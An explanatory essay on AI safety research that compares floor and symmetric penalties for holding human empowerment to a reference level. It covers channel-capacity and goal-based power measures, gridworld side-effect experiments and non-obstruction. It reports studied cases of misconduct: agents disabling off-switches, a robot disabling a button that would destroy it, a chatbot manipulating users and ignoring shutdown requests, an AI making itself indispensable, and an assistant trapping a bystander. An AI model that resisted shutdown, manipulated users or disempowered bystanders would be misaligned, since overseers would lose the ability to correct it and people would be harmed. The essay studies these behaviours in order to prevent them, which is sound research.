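# Forbidding Losses or Penalizing All Change: Two Ways to Hold Human Empowerment to a Reference Level

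## What is human empowerment, and with what can it be compared?

Researchers in AI safety use "human empowerment" to mean the range of outcomes that a person or group can bring about if they choose to. A new road increases people's empowerment and a lost passport reduces it, whether or not they planned to travel. AI systems can increase or reduce people's empowerment while working on something else. A designer who wants an AI to take that effect into account needs a way to measure empowerment and a reference level to compare the measurements with.

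Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, ran a small simulation in which a robot increases a person's empowerment. It takes place in a gridworld, a floor plan of square cells on which agents move one step at a time. A simulated person behind a locked door wants to reach one particular cell. The robot has no information about which cell that is, and its reward depends only on how many cells the person could reach. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

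Losses can be harder to see. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, describes a driver who asks an assistant for directions, stops checking them because they are usually right, and a year later cannot work out the route alone. The lost skill alone does not determine whether the driver has lost power. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in real conversations with AI assistants, does not count people as disempowered when they forget how to navigate by the stars but gain access to GPS. On that view, the driver is worse off only to the extent that the assistant might be unavailable, wrong or serving someone else's interests.

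Two rules could hold an AI to a reference level, the amount of power used for comparison (often called the baseline in papers). The floor penalizes the AI only when people's power falls below the reference, while the symmetric penalty applies to any distance from it, above or below. If the reference is the person's power with the door still locked, the robot is penalized for unlocking it only under the symmetric penalty.

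### Power as the capacity of a channel

The technical sense of "empowerment" comes from *Empowerment*, a 2005 paper on artificial life by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv. They wanted one quantity that would explain why sugar is good for a bacterium, rank for a chimpanzee and money for a person, and they proposed that each brings more options. Because several actions may lead to the same result, and one action may lead to different results, they measured options using information theory instead of counting the available actions. They treated a sequence of actions as a message that the agent sends into the world, and what its sensors register some steps later as the message it gets back.

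Mutual information, written $I(A;S)$, is the number of bits that the received signal $S$ contains, on average, about the actions $A$. Empowerment is the largest value this can take over all the ways in which the agent might choose its actions, a quantity that engineers call the capacity of the channel:

$$\text{empowerment} = \max_{p(a)} I(A;S)$$

A person using a panel of four buttons, each of which lights a different lamp, has 2 bits of empowerment. If two of the buttons light the same lamp instead, only three distinguishable results remain, and empowerment falls to $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits. If every button lights the same lamp, or a lamp chosen at random, empowerment is zero. A later survey, *Empowerment — An Introduction* (2013), describes empowerment as how much an agent can "reliably and perceptibly influence the world".

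The word "perceptibly" reflects the 2005 definition, which measures how much an agent's actions can influence its own sensors. If a patient can make a certain neuron fire but never perceives the result, this ability adds nothing to the patient's empowerment, even if a surgeon notices it. Later work on assisting people usually replaces the sensor reading with the resulting state of the world.

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) leaves out the maximum in the formula and computes the mutual information under a simulated person's actual behaviour, which it calls effective empowerment. Someone who always makes the same choice has zero effective empowerment, however many alternatives are open. Channel capacity, which keeps the maximum, includes alternatives that nobody takes up, so it is closer to the ordinary idea of being able to do something if one chooses.

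### Power as a count of attainable goals

Heitzig and Potham start from goals instead. Their measure needs three pieces of vocabulary that the study of decision-making machines uses throughout. A state is a full description of the situation at one moment, an action is what an agent can do in it, and a policy is the agent's rule for picking actions in each state. A goal $g$ is then a set of states that a person might want the world to be in, and $C(s,g)$ is the person's chance of attaining that goal starting from state $s$. Individual power is

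$$I(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} C(s,g)^{\zeta}$$

where the sum runs over every goal the person might have and the exponent $\zeta$ is greater than 1. The 2025 paper chose this form largely for the incentives it gives a robot. A revised version, Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derives it from seven axioms, which leave open only the unit and the size of the exponent. The logarithm follows from the requirement that a person's power in two unconnected situations should add up. The exponent exceeds 1 because of a stated preference for reliability: a little more chance of a likely goal should be worth more than the same addition to an unlikely one.

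When a person can attain any one of $k$ goals for certain, every term in the sum is $1^{\zeta}=1$, the sum is $k$, and power is $\log_2 k$ bits. Eight sure options make 3 bits and sixteen make 4. One bit of power is therefore one doubling of the outcomes a person can reliably bring about, and losing half of one's sure options always costs exactly one bit, whether that means four out of eight or four thousand out of eight thousand. (The 2026 version also discounts goals that take longer to reach. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step and $\zeta = 2$, one step of delay on everything costs about 0.03 bits, small enough to ignore in simple examples.)

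The two measures differ when options are uncertain. Suppose a person can pick between two coin tosses, one deciding between outcomes A and B and the other between C and D. Channel capacity is 1 bit, the same as for a free choice between two certain outcomes, because the result always reveals which toss the person picked. Each of the four outcomes is attainable with probability one half, so on the goal-based measure with $\zeta=2$ the sum is $4 \times \tfrac14 = 1$ and power is zero. A choice between two certain outcomes still scores 1 bit on that measure. The goal-based figure is more sensible for anyone who wants outcome A.

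Heitzig and Potham prefer goals mainly because channel capacity, in their view, has no clear interpretation as the capability to attain anything. They add that it is hard to compute and leaves out human error. Their own measure includes a model of how people really behave, so $C(s,g)$ falls when someone is likely to choose badly. For a menu of $k$ options that each lead to a different outcome, channel capacity is highest for the longest menu possible. Under the goal-based measure, power peaks at roughly $(e^{\beta}-1)/(\zeta-1)$ options, where $\beta$ describes how dependably the person picks the one they want. For $\beta = 3$ and $\zeta = 2$, power peaks at about 2.4 bits with about 19 options and falls to 1.5 bits with 100.

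The goal-based measure also has oddities. Heitzig and Potham consider a person who faces $k$ possible outcomes and has no influence over them. The person's power is 0 if one outcome is certain, and $-\log_2 k$ if all are equally likely and the exponent $\zeta$ is 2. With eight outcomes, pure chance therefore gives $-3$ bits and full control gives $+3$. They find this symmetry attractive and give it as a reason for setting $\zeta$ to 2. But an AI that replaced the eight-way lottery with a single fixed result would raise the person's measured power by 3 bits without giving them any choice, while channel capacity would stay at zero.

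Somebody also has to draw up the list of goals. Splitting every goal into two equally attainable variants adds one bit to everyone's measured power without changing anything in the world. The 2026 paper concedes that goals which come in many variations can distort the result. This matters less for comparisons than for absolute figures, because an even split adds the same bit to the reference level and cancels out, although an uneven split does not.

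### Three reference levels on one timeline

Most proposals for limiting an AI's impact assume that one of its actions amounts to doing nothing. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues at DeepMind, 2018) defines this action as the one with the same effect as switching the AI off for one step. The paper uses it to distinguish three situations with which the present one can be compared, and each gives a reference level for people's power.

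The starting-state reference is the power people had when the AI was switched on. The no-action reference is the power they would have now if the AI had done nothing since then. The stepwise reference is the power they would have if the AI had taken all its earlier actions but skipped its latest one. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise reference.

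Some invented numbers for the locked-door gridworld show how the three differ. The person's room has eight cells, and another eight lie beyond the door. At step 1 the robot unlocks the door. At step 2 a burst pipe floods half the cells on each side while the robot stands idle. At step 3 the robot parks a crate in the doorway while the person is still in the room. The table gives the number of cells the person can reach at each moment, along with that number converted to bits.

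| Moment | Actual power | Starting-state reference | No-action reference | Stepwise reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot switched on, door locked | 3 bits | 3 bits | 3 bits | none yet |
| Step 1: robot unlocks the door | 4 bits | 3 bits | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| Step 2: flood, robot idle | 3 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits | 3 bits |
| Step 3: robot blocks the doorway | 2 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits | 3 bits |

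After step 3 the person has 2 bits. This is one bit below the starting-state reference because of the flood, and one bit below the stepwise reference because of the crate. It is not below the no-action reference, because without the robot the flood would have left four dry cells behind a door that was still locked.

Turner and colleagues point out that each choice of reference carries an assumption about what deserves protection. A designer who uses the starting state trusts the world as it was at the outset, while one who uses the no-action reference trusts the processes then under way, wherever they would have led. The stepwise reference allows those processes, including other people's reactions, to keep adjusting to what the AI has done. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that the no-action scenario is a common choice in research on side effects.

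The references also differ in how much an AI must find out. For the starting-state reference, the AI need only assess empowerment once, at switch-on, and store the figure. The other two are counterfactuals, so the AI has to estimate what would have happened in a world that never came about. For the no-action reference, it must simulate the whole history since switch-on without itself in it, including what people would have done differently, and errors can build up. For the stepwise reference, it only has to imagine one step from a situation it has just observed.

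However, looking only one step ahead often misses delayed effects. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an AI puts a vase on a conveyor belt that will carry it to its destruction. One step later the vase is intact whether or not the AI acted, and by the time it breaks, the reference already includes the vase being on the belt. The remedy is to compare the futures with and without the action over many steps, assuming the AI stays idle afterward. This requires a predictive model of the world, which removes much of the advantage in simplicity. Krakovna and colleagues gave their agents a perfect simulator for this purpose, but no such simulator exists for a household, let alone an economy.

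An AI that estimates its own reference level partly sets its own standard. If it underestimates what people would have managed without it, the no-action reference will be too low and real losses will go undetected. Heitzig and Potham raise a related worry about their own approach, that training could produce "convenient" but inaccurate models of the world, leading to a kind of wishful thinking.

Doing nothing can also be a poor standard. Krakovna and colleagues observe that a self-driving car that does nothing on a winding road will crash, so almost anything else it does looks harmless by comparison. The same problem arises wherever people have come to rely on an AI. Oberman measures a person's loss against what the original, unassisted person could have attained, and lists as a limitation that unassisted competence fades with disuse. A driver whose assistant fails after a year of turn-by-turn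 directions is in a very different position from a driver who never had one, and the no-action reference describes the second driver.

None of these levels has a definite value until the designer also specifies what the AI will do next, because in the goal-based measure a person's chance of attaining a goal depends on it. If someone behind a locked door can count on the robot to open it, they already have, by the formula, nearly all the power they will have once it is open. To avoid this, each value in the table is calculated as if the robot stood idle from that moment on. A different assumption will change the numbers in every column.

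### People's power and the AI's own

Most of the early experiments with these references measured the AI's abilities rather than people's power. Krakovna and colleagues ask how easily the AI could get from the present state to other states. Turner and colleagues use the AI's attainable utility, meaning how well it could achieve a given goal from a given situation. They focus on the AI because designers make mistakes in specifying its task, and an AI that preserves its ability to pursue many different goals will probably still be able to pursue the right one once the designers have corrected it.

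An AI's power and a person's often change together, as when a flooded corridor hinders both, but they can also change separately. A robot that locks the person in and keeps the key can still reach every cell, while the person has lost access to half of them. If the robot hands over its only key, its own power may fall as the person's rises. Yang and colleagues point out more generally that a state of the world can remain accessible even when a bystander's actions no longer affect whether it comes about. In their example, a scheduling assistant keeps booking scarce meeting rooms for a manager, so the rooms are still in use but the rest of the team has less say over when it can meet.

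Their own experiments did measure power on simulated people. They trained assistants to serve one user in randomly generated gridworlds and compared a bystander's effective empowerment with its level under a reference assistant, for instance one that acts at random. The bystander lost power in 27 to 96 percent of the environments, depending on the set-up, although the assistants were not designed to harm anyone. The random reference differs from the three on the timeline because an assistant that acts at random still does something.

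The experiments by Krakovna and colleagues and by Turner and colleagues thus provide direct evidence about AIs that guard their own power, but evidence about human empowerment only by analogy. The analogy is good where an AI's behaviour follows from the comparison with a reference level, for example because the reference lies in the past and the world has since changed. It is much weaker where the result depends on something that affects the AI's abilities but not a person's, such as the AI's off-switch.

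## What exactly does each rule penalize?

Krakovna and colleagues wrote a whole family of side-effect penalties as one formula, and the floor and the symmetric penalty differ in only one part of it. A side effect is a change that an AI makes while doing its task and that the task did not call for. The penalty is

$$\text{penalty}=\sum_x w_x\, f\bigl(V_x(\text{reference})-V_x(\text{actual})\bigr)$$

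Each $x$ is a source of value, such as a goal someone might have or a place they might want to reach. $V_x$ is how good a situation is for that source, and the weight $w_x$ is how much the source counts. The difference $d$ is the reference value minus the actual value, so it is positive after a loss and negative after a gain. The function $f$ converts $d$ into a penalty.

The floor uses the truncated difference, $f(d)=\max(d,0)$, which keeps losses at full size and turns every gain into zero. The symmetric penalty uses the absolute difference, $f(d)=|d|$, which drops the sign. Since

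$$|d|=\max(d,0)+\max(-d,0)$$

the symmetric penalty is the floor plus an equally steep charge on gains. If two AIs differ only in this function and behave differently, the extra charge is the reason.

Krakovna and colleagues' relative reachability measure is the best-known early use of the truncated difference. Its sources of value are all possible states of the world, weighted equally, and $V_x$ is how easily the AI can reach state $x$. Turner and colleagues' method, attainable utility preservation, uses the absolute difference. Its sources of value are auxiliary reward functions, which are scoring rules that can be unrelated to the AI's task, and $V_x$ is the utility the AI can attain under reward function $x$.

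The two rules are easy to confuse. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, write that attainable utility preservation uses the absolute value, which penalizes gains as well as losses, but two sentences later they describe the method as penalizing any change that reduces the AI's abilities.

Turner and colleagues admit that penalizing gains looks odd at first, since nobody minds if an AI becomes better at the right task. They do it because an AI that avoids being switched off gains abilities compared with being off. *Towards a New Impact Measure*, the essay that proposed attainable utility preservation, argues more generally. It takes "bad impact" to be a decrease in our ability to achieve our goals, then drops the word "bad" and takes impact to be a change in that ability in either direction. Using up resources reduces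 what an AI can attain and collecting them increases it, so a rule that ignores gains does not penalize collecting. This argument is about what the AI can attain, so it does not automatically apply to a person who gains a key.

A designer can pair either function with any reference level, any list of sources and any weights. The early methods obscured this because each came with its own combination. In the tests by Turner and colleagues, relative reachability used the truncated difference with the no-action reference, while attainable utility preservation used the absolute difference with the stepwise reference. Because the methods differed in both function and reference level, comparing them cannot show which difference mattered. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five of their tests if it used both the absolute difference and the stepwise reference.

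A floor makes sense only if more of the measured quantity is better than less. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, describe an older proposal in which an AI tracks billions of features of the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange, and keeps them all near their reference values. Neither a rise nor a fall in air pressure counts as a loss, so only a symmetric penalty fits. For people's power, more is better, at least roughly, so a designer can choose either a floor or a symmetric penalty.

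### Eight options, sixteen or four

In this example, a person has eight sure options, or 3 bits of power, which is the reference level. An AI can open a door, which gives the person sixteen options (4 bits), or close one, which leaves four (2 bits). For simplicity, the person's total power is the only source of value and has a weight of 1. Opening a door gives $d = 3-4 = -1$, and closing one gives $d = 3-2 = 1$. The floor penalty is 0 for opening a door and 1 for closing one, while the symmetric penalty is 1 for either.

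What the AI does also depends on its task. It maximizes

$$\text{task reward} - \lambda \times \text{penalty}$$

where the penalty weight $\lambda$ sets how many points of reward one bit of deviation costs. Doing nothing earns nothing and costs nothing, so the AI acts whenever the result is above zero. Suppose that either action would complete a task worth 5 points.

| Action and rule | Penalty | Result with $\lambda = 2$ | Result with $\lambda = 10$ |
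|---|---|---|---|
| Open the door, floor | 0 bits | 5, acts | 5, acts |
| Open the door, symmetric penalty | 1 bit | 3, acts | −5, stays idle |
| Close the door, floor | 1 bit | 3, acts | −5, stays idle |
| Close the door, symmetric penalty | 1 bit | 3, acts | −5, stays idle |

Under the floor rule, any weight above 5 stops the AI from closing the door and leaves it free to open one. No weight does this under the symmetric penalty, because the AI is willing to do either below 5 and does neither above 5.

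The rules can also lead to opposite choices when both actions complete the task. Suppose closing the door completes it a little faster and earns 6 points, opening the door earns 5, and $\lambda$ is 2. Under the symmetric penalty, closing scores 4 and opening scores 3, so the AI closes the door and halves the person's options for one extra point. Under the floor, opening scores 5 and closing scores 4, so the AI opens the door.

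In a related example from Lindner and colleagues, a chemical plant's AI is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. The AI picks the reaction with the least waste, which may be the most toxic one, and adjusting the penalty's weight only determines whether the plant runs at all. A floor would not help, because the penalty measures mass instead of harm. The function $f$ distinguishes increases from decreases, but only in the quantity the designer has chosen for $V$.

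The symmetry also depends on the units. In bits, doubling and halving are equally far from the reference. If the penalty counted options instead, opening the door would be a deviation of eight and closing it a deviation of four, so the symmetric penalty would be twice as large for the gain as for the loss. Relative reachability takes no logarithm, so with the absolute difference it would also tend to penalize the gain more. The floor does not penalize the gain in either unit.

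The AI behaves differently under the two rules as the penalty weight grows. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) apply the absolute difference to language-model agents and prove that beyond a certain weight the agent always takes its default action, provided that every other action deviates at least slightly. Under a floor, gains count as zero deviation and are not penalized at any weight, so the AI gives up every task that lowers people's power and keeps all the others.

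### Soft floors and hard floors

The floor in the table is soft, meaning that a large enough task reward can outweigh the penalty for falling below it. With $\lambda = 10$, the AI closes the door for a task worth 11 points. A hard floor is a constraint. The AI considers only actions that keep the person at 3 bits or more, and takes the one with the highest task reward among them, so it will not close the door for any task reward, however large.

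This difference shrinks if task reward has a ceiling. When no task can earn more than 5 points, a weight of 6 rules out losing a whole bit, just as a constraint would. But the penalty for losing half a bit is only 3 points, which the task reward may still exceed. *Towards a New Impact Measure* relies on such a ceiling, limiting its AI to 1 point in total. The AI works out the impact of making a single paperclip, and the designer allows it some multiple of that amount. Any action with a larger impact is penalized by more than 1 point, so the AI never takes it.

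Similarly, in the gridworlds of Turner and colleagues, reaching the goal earned the AI 1 point but also ended the episode. That left it unable to attain anything else, which incurred a penalty of exactly $\lambda$. Finishing the task therefore earned $1-\lambda$ in total, so the AI never finished when $\lambda$ was above 1.

In well-behaved problems, the soft version has the same solution as the hard one at a particular weight, called the Lagrange multiplier of the constraint. Lindner and colleagues point out that a designer could use this weight to express a constraint. It is hard to find, because task reward comes in points and power in bits, and the weight has to convert one into the other. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high weight and lowering it until the AI does something useful, which reduces the risk of deploying an AI that is not cautious enough. Lindner and colleagues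 object that the range of useful weights can be very small. Lowering the weight in fixed steps might then take the AI straight from idleness to unsafe behaviour. In the example of the two doors, no weight is useful under the symmetric penalty.

A hard floor is difficult to apply in practice because nearly everything an AI does briefly reduces somebody's power a little. Delaying everything by one step reduces it by about 0.03 bits in Heitzig and Potham's measure, so a robot forbidden to cause any shortfall could not cross a corridor in front of someone. The designer therefore has to add a tolerance, a size of shortfall that the rule ignores, so that the constraint becomes, say, $d \le 0.1$. A soft floor needs no tolerance because it penalizes small shortfalls only slightly. With $\lambda = 10$, the penalty for the corridor delay is 0.3 points.

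Heitzig and Potham mention two hard constraints on an AI in their 2026 paper but develop neither. Both apply to long-term power, a single number that combines the power of all the people concerned, now and later, across possible outcomes. One requires that long-term power never decrease, and the other that it never fall below its initial value.

If we treat the person's bits in the example as the long-term figure, the AI raises it from 3 to 4 by opening the door. Suppose a later task requires the door to be closed again. The never-decrease constraint forbids this because every gain becomes the new minimum, while the initial-value constraint allows it because the person started with 3 bits. Under the never-decrease constraint, an AI that foresees the later task therefore has a reason not to open the door, so the constraint can discourage temporary gains even though it doesn't penalize gains.

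The initial-value constraint uses the starting-state reference. The never-decrease constraint resembles the stepwise reference, but it compares people's power with their actual power a moment earlier, which makes it stricter when something other than the AI causes a loss. Heitzig and Potham warn that such constraints may be impossible to satisfy, and they go on to study a robot that has no reference level and tends to choose whatever gives people more long-term power.

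### How the gridworld experiments compared the two functions

In 2019, for the second version of their 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues compared the truncated and absolute differences in small gridworlds, each built to test for one unwanted behavior. In one, the AI walks to a goal past a conveyor belt carrying sushi, which it could take off. In another, it earns its reward by lifting a vase off a belt that would otherwise carry it to destruction, and it could then put the vase back. In a third, the short route to the goal permanently pushes a box into a corner, while a longer route leaves the box movable. Another has an off-switch that ends the episode early unless the AI disables it.

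The AIs learned by tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated long-run reward for each action in each state and corrects the estimates by trial and error. Each AI trained for 10,000 episodes. At first it acted entirely at random. The share of random actions fell steadily to zero over the first 9,000 episodes, and in the last 1,000 the AI always took the action with the highest estimated reward.

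The experimenters combined the three reference levels with three measures of deviation. They tested two of these measures, relative reachability and attainable utility, with both functions. The third, unreachability, measures only how easily the AI could still get back to the reference state, so it has no separate version for gains. They tested most combinations with and without a discount for states that take longer to reach. They repeated every run with 20 random seeds and scaled the results so that 1 is the best possible behaviour and 0 is the unsafe behaviour that the world was designed to encourage.

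For each penalty in each world, they tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one with the best average score over the last 100 episodes. The AI never saw this score, but it took account of the side effects that the penalty was meant to prevent, and a designer outside a gridworld would have no such score to tune against. A pass therefore shows that some weight works, but not that anyone could find it in practice. A score of 0 is stronger evidence, because none of the eight weights made the penalty work.

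The choice of function rarely mattered. It made little difference with the sushi or the box, but with the no-action reference, it determined whether one version of relative reachability put the vase back on the belt and whether the AI disabled its off-switch. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a summary of this work on DeepMind's safety research blog, describes the measure of deviation as a filter for the properties of the reference level. By that description, a designer can choose the function and the reference separately but cannot predict the effect of one without knowing the other.

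Turner and colleagues ran their own comparison with a different kind of agent, which planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world and had a penalty covering 30 randomly generated reward functions. They changed one part of the method at a time across five gridworlds, giving 1 point for completing the task and subtracting 2 for a side effect. The version that penalized only decreases matched the original in four worlds and failed in the one with the off-switch. According to the DeepMind post, the two teams wrote their tests separately and got similar results. The exception was the starting-state reference in the off-switch world, where agents left the switch alone in one team's experiments and disabled it in the other's.

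These tests are old and used toy worlds, and the agents were lookup tables or short-range planners, which are very different from current AI systems. The two teams' results agree, so a programming error is unlikely, but both teams measured the AI's own abilities rather than people's power.

Later work has tended to build on one of the functions. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applies attainable utility preservation to large, randomly generated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules. The agent completed its task and avoided many side effects with a penalty based on a single random reward function. Krakovna built on the other function in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), which rewards an AI for staying able to do tasks it might receive later. The version of the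 formula that Naiff and Goel give applies the truncated difference to time, so the AI loses credit if it would need more steps for a future task than it would from the reference situation, but gains none for needing fewer.

Naiff and Goel also report a theoretical comparison in which an AI can build a helper. If a rule discourages the AI from gaining abilities, the AI can give the new abilities to the helper instead, and the rule will miss them because it measures only the AI's own abilities. Building a helper doesn't get the AI around a rule that discourages it from losing abilities. An AI can therefore evade the symmetric penalty on gains more easily than the one on losses. By contrast, a penalty on changes in people's power would count a change in what people can do whichever machine caused it, as long as the comparison looks far enough ahead to include what the helper does.

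## Should the floor protect total power, or each goal and each person?

A person's total power stays the same when they lose some options and gain equally many others, so neither rule discourages such a swap if it measures only the total. Krakovna and colleagues raised this problem when they considered penalizing reductions in the AI's empowerment instead of reductions in the reachability of each state. Suppose the AI takes the sushi off the conveyor belt and puts a vase in its place. The vase will break at the end of the belt, making every state with an intact vase unreachable, but the sushi survives, which keeps other states reachable. If the AI's empowerment is unchanged overall, as it could be, the penalty is zero even though the AI has destroyed a vase.

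The same arithmetic applies to a person's power. Suppose the person with eight sure options faces sixteen possible outcomes in all. An AI renovating the building permanently closes four of the person's rooms and opens four others. The person still has eight options, or 3 bits, so the floor penalty and the symmetric penalty are both zero.

To apply the rules option by option, we can give each of the sixteen outcomes a weight of 1/16 and a value of 1 if the person can bring it about, or 0 if not. The floor penalty is then 4/16 because it counts only the four lost options, and the symmetric penalty is 8/16 because it also counts the four new ones.

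| Action | Floor on the total | Symmetric penalty on the total | Floor on each option | Symmetric penalty on each option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a door (8 options become 16) | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 | 8/16 |
| Close a door (8 become 4) | 1 bit | 1 bit | 4/16 | 4/16 |
| Swap four options for four others | 0 bits | 0 bits | 4/16 | 8/16 |

When applied to each option separately, the floor penalizes the swap as much as closing the door, because gaining the new rooms does not make up for losing the old ones. The symmetric penalty is as high for the swap as for opening the door.

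If the total is a weighted count of options, with no logarithm, a floor on the total can never exceed the floor on each option:

$$\max\Bigl(\sum_x w_x d_x,\;0\Bigr)\;\le\;\sum_x w_x\max(d_x,0)$$

On the left, gains cancel losses before the floor discards any remaining gain. The two sides are equal only if the action brings no losses or no gains. The same inequality holds with absolute values, so the symmetric penalty on the total can also hide losses.

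Counting each option separately has its own problem, because somebody has to decide when two options are the same. Suppose the AI permanently repaints the front door from red to blue, and the person has no paint to change it back. If an option is an exact state of the world, the person loses all eight options with a red door and gains eight with a blue door. The floor on each option now gives 8/16, twice what it gave for closing half the rooms, and the symmetric penalty reaches its maximum of 16/16. Total power stays the same, which seems right when only the door's color has changed.

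Coarser options avoid this. "Be in the kitchen" remains available whatever the color of the door, and Heitzig and Potham's measure allows goals this coarse because it defines a goal as a set of states. Krakovna and colleagues instead suggest weighting states, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback, because people care much more about reaching some states than others. Heitzig and Potham's measure does not allow weights, because its neutrality axiom requires that a person's power depend only on how many goals they can attain and how reliably, whichever goals those are. An AI using this measure therefore overlooks swaps by design. Heitzig and Potham accept this because they do not want the AI to rely on guesses about what people want, which changes over time and cannot be reliably inferred from behavior.

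A hard floor on each option would also be very restrictive. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an AI that has to make an omelette. If a constraint requires the starting state to remain reachable, the AI can never break an egg, however large the reward, so they prefer a penalty.

### A floor under every goal

Non-obstruction is a floor on each goal in a chosen set $S$. Alexander Turner, the lead author of *Conservative Agency*, proposed it in 2020. An AI is non-obstructive if

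$$V_g(\text{on})\;\ge\;V_g(\text{off})\quad\text{for every goal } g \text{ in } S$$

Here $V_g(\text{on})$ is how well a person could achieve $g$ after switching the AI on, if $g$ were their goal and they pursued it with their actual abilities. $V_g(\text{off})$ is the same quantity if they never switch the AI on. In the terms used so far, this is a hard floor with the no-action reference and a separate source of value for each goal. The designer chooses $S$ and can leave out goals such as torturing someone.

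When $S$ is broad, the condition makes it hard for an AI to decide outcomes for people. Suppose a person can make themselves tea or coffee. An AI that always serves tea lowers the attainable utility of the goal "drink coffee" from 1 to 0. An AI can protect both goals without knowing which one the person has, but only if the person's actions still determine what they drink.

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, analyzed non-obstruction in a simplified setting with a single shutdown decision. The AI acts, a person either asks it to shut down or lets it continue, and the AI then obeys or disobeys. Their running example is a chatbot whose training rewards it for keeping people in conversation. It could manipulate a user into staying, or open a new chat window after the user asks it to stop. In their version, the AI is non-obstructive if, for every goal on a list, the person does at least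 as well as they would if the AI shut down at that point. Each goal comes with a description of how the person would behave if they had that goal.

Carey and Everitt proved that this condition is equivalent to two requirements. The AI must always shut down on request (obedience), and it must ensure that the person asks for shutdown whenever continuing would be worse for them, given the information they have (vigilance). The equivalence covers all changes of goal and behavior that leave the person as vigilant as before. In one half of the proof, they take any AI that fails either requirement and construct a goal for which the failure causes as large a loss as they like. Such an AI would therefore still fail if the condition allowed a fixed amount of loss.

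An AI must do more than guess correctly when people want it off. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what the user asks, yet shuts down exactly when the user's underlying preferences call for it. If the user comes to care only about being obeyed, their expected utility is −1 with this chatbot and 0 if it shuts down.

A rule about total power gives no such protection. Heitzig and Potham's power-increasing robot usually leaves a pause button working, but for most parameter values it disables a button that would destroy it, because people would permanently lose its help. This obstructs anyone who wants to destroy the robot, but the robot's help with other goals more than makes up for that in the total.

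Carey and Everitt's result depends on their reference level, which differs from Turner's. They compare the person's situation with what it would be if the AI were shut down after acting, so an AI can lower the reference level by making itself indispensable. Suppose a person would have a utility of 0 if they had never switched the AI on. The AI takes over so many of their affairs that shutting it down would now leave them at −10, while letting it run leaves them at −2. The AI passes Carey and Everitt's test, because −2 is better than −10, but fails Turner's, because −2 is worse than 0. Carey and Everitt rule out such cases with a further requirement called caution, which non-obstruction in their sense does not imply. Caution requires that the person's expected utility after a shutdown not fall below a neutral level of zero.

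### Small losses for large gains

A strict floor under every goal allows only changes that lower no goal's score, which economists call Pareto improvements. This can rule out very good trades. Suppose a person has three possible goals and could attain 100 points on each without the AI. Plan A would change these scores by (+1, 0, 0) and plan B by (−1, +10, +10). The floor permits plan A and forbids plan B. If the person does not yet know which goal is theirs and considers all three equally likely, their expected gain is a third of a point from plan A and more than six points from plan B. A strict floor can even give the AI a reason to withhold information that would lead people to give up a little of one goal for much more of another.

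The symmetric penalty handles this case worse because plan A deviates from the reference by 1 point in total and plan B by 21. A soft floor penalizes plan B for only 1 point, and the task reward may well outweigh that penalty.

A hard floor can allow plan B if it includes a tolerance, such as requiring the AI to preserve at least 98 percent of each attainable utility. Plan B keeps 99 percent of the first goal, so it passes. This tolerance also permits short delays. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, delaying every goal by two steps preserves 98.01 percent of its value, which passes, while delaying it by three preserves 97.03 percent, which fails. But small losses can add up if the tolerance resets with each action.

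A percentage tolerance also requires a scale with a meaningful zero. If the first goal had been at 10 points instead of 100, losing one point would have been a 10 percent loss, and plan B would have failed. Many utility scales have no natural zero, so adding 90 points to every score would change whether plan B passes without changing anything in the world. The probability of attaining a goal does have a natural zero, so a percentage tolerance suits Heitzig and Potham's goals better than it suits arbitrary reward functions.

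A small tolerance doesn't help if the reference level is very uneven. Suppose that without the AI, people would commit too early to one narrow goal and end up with scores of 95, 20 and 20. An AI that could bring all three to 80 would fail because the floor requires at least 93.1 on the first, even though that high score may be the result of a mistake.

How much this matters depends on what people would do without the AI. Over a month, most people can make some progress toward most of their possible goals, so the reference is probably fairly even across goals. Over decades, people might build other powerful AI systems or make irreversible commitments, and a few goals could become much easier to achieve than the rest. A floor with the no-action reference is therefore easier to defend over short periods.

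Turner offered non-obstruction as a way of thinking about why people want AI to be corrigible, meaning that it lets them correct it and does not manipulate them. He did not intend it as a rule by which an AI would choose its actions. The trade-off between plans A and B matters less for his purpose, since an explanation of why correction is valuable does not have to rank every plan. It is a serious problem for a designer who wants to turn the condition into a constraint. Such a designer would also need to predict how people would behave under every goal in the set, both with the AI and without it.

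### One person's power and another's

Swaps are harder to excuse when one person loses the options and another gains them. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) reports an earlier version of the bystander experiments and shows how easily an assistant can cause such a swap. Each gridworld contains two simulated people, a user and a bystander, and an assistant that learns by trial and error to increase the user's power without knowing what either person wants. In the first of four hand-designed layouts, the user starts in a corner behind movable boxes, and a narrow hallway connects parts of the grid. Both people earn a reward for touching a key and then reaching a star. They can stand on the star at the same time, so they are not competing.

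The assistant learned to push a box into the hallway, which gave the user more room and trapped the bystander. It could have helped the user just as much by stepping aside and leaving the box alone. The bystander lost power in all four layouts, no matter which of four measures of the user's power or choice the assistant maximized. In one layout, the assistant could freeze the bystander for four time steps, and it did so more often as training went on.

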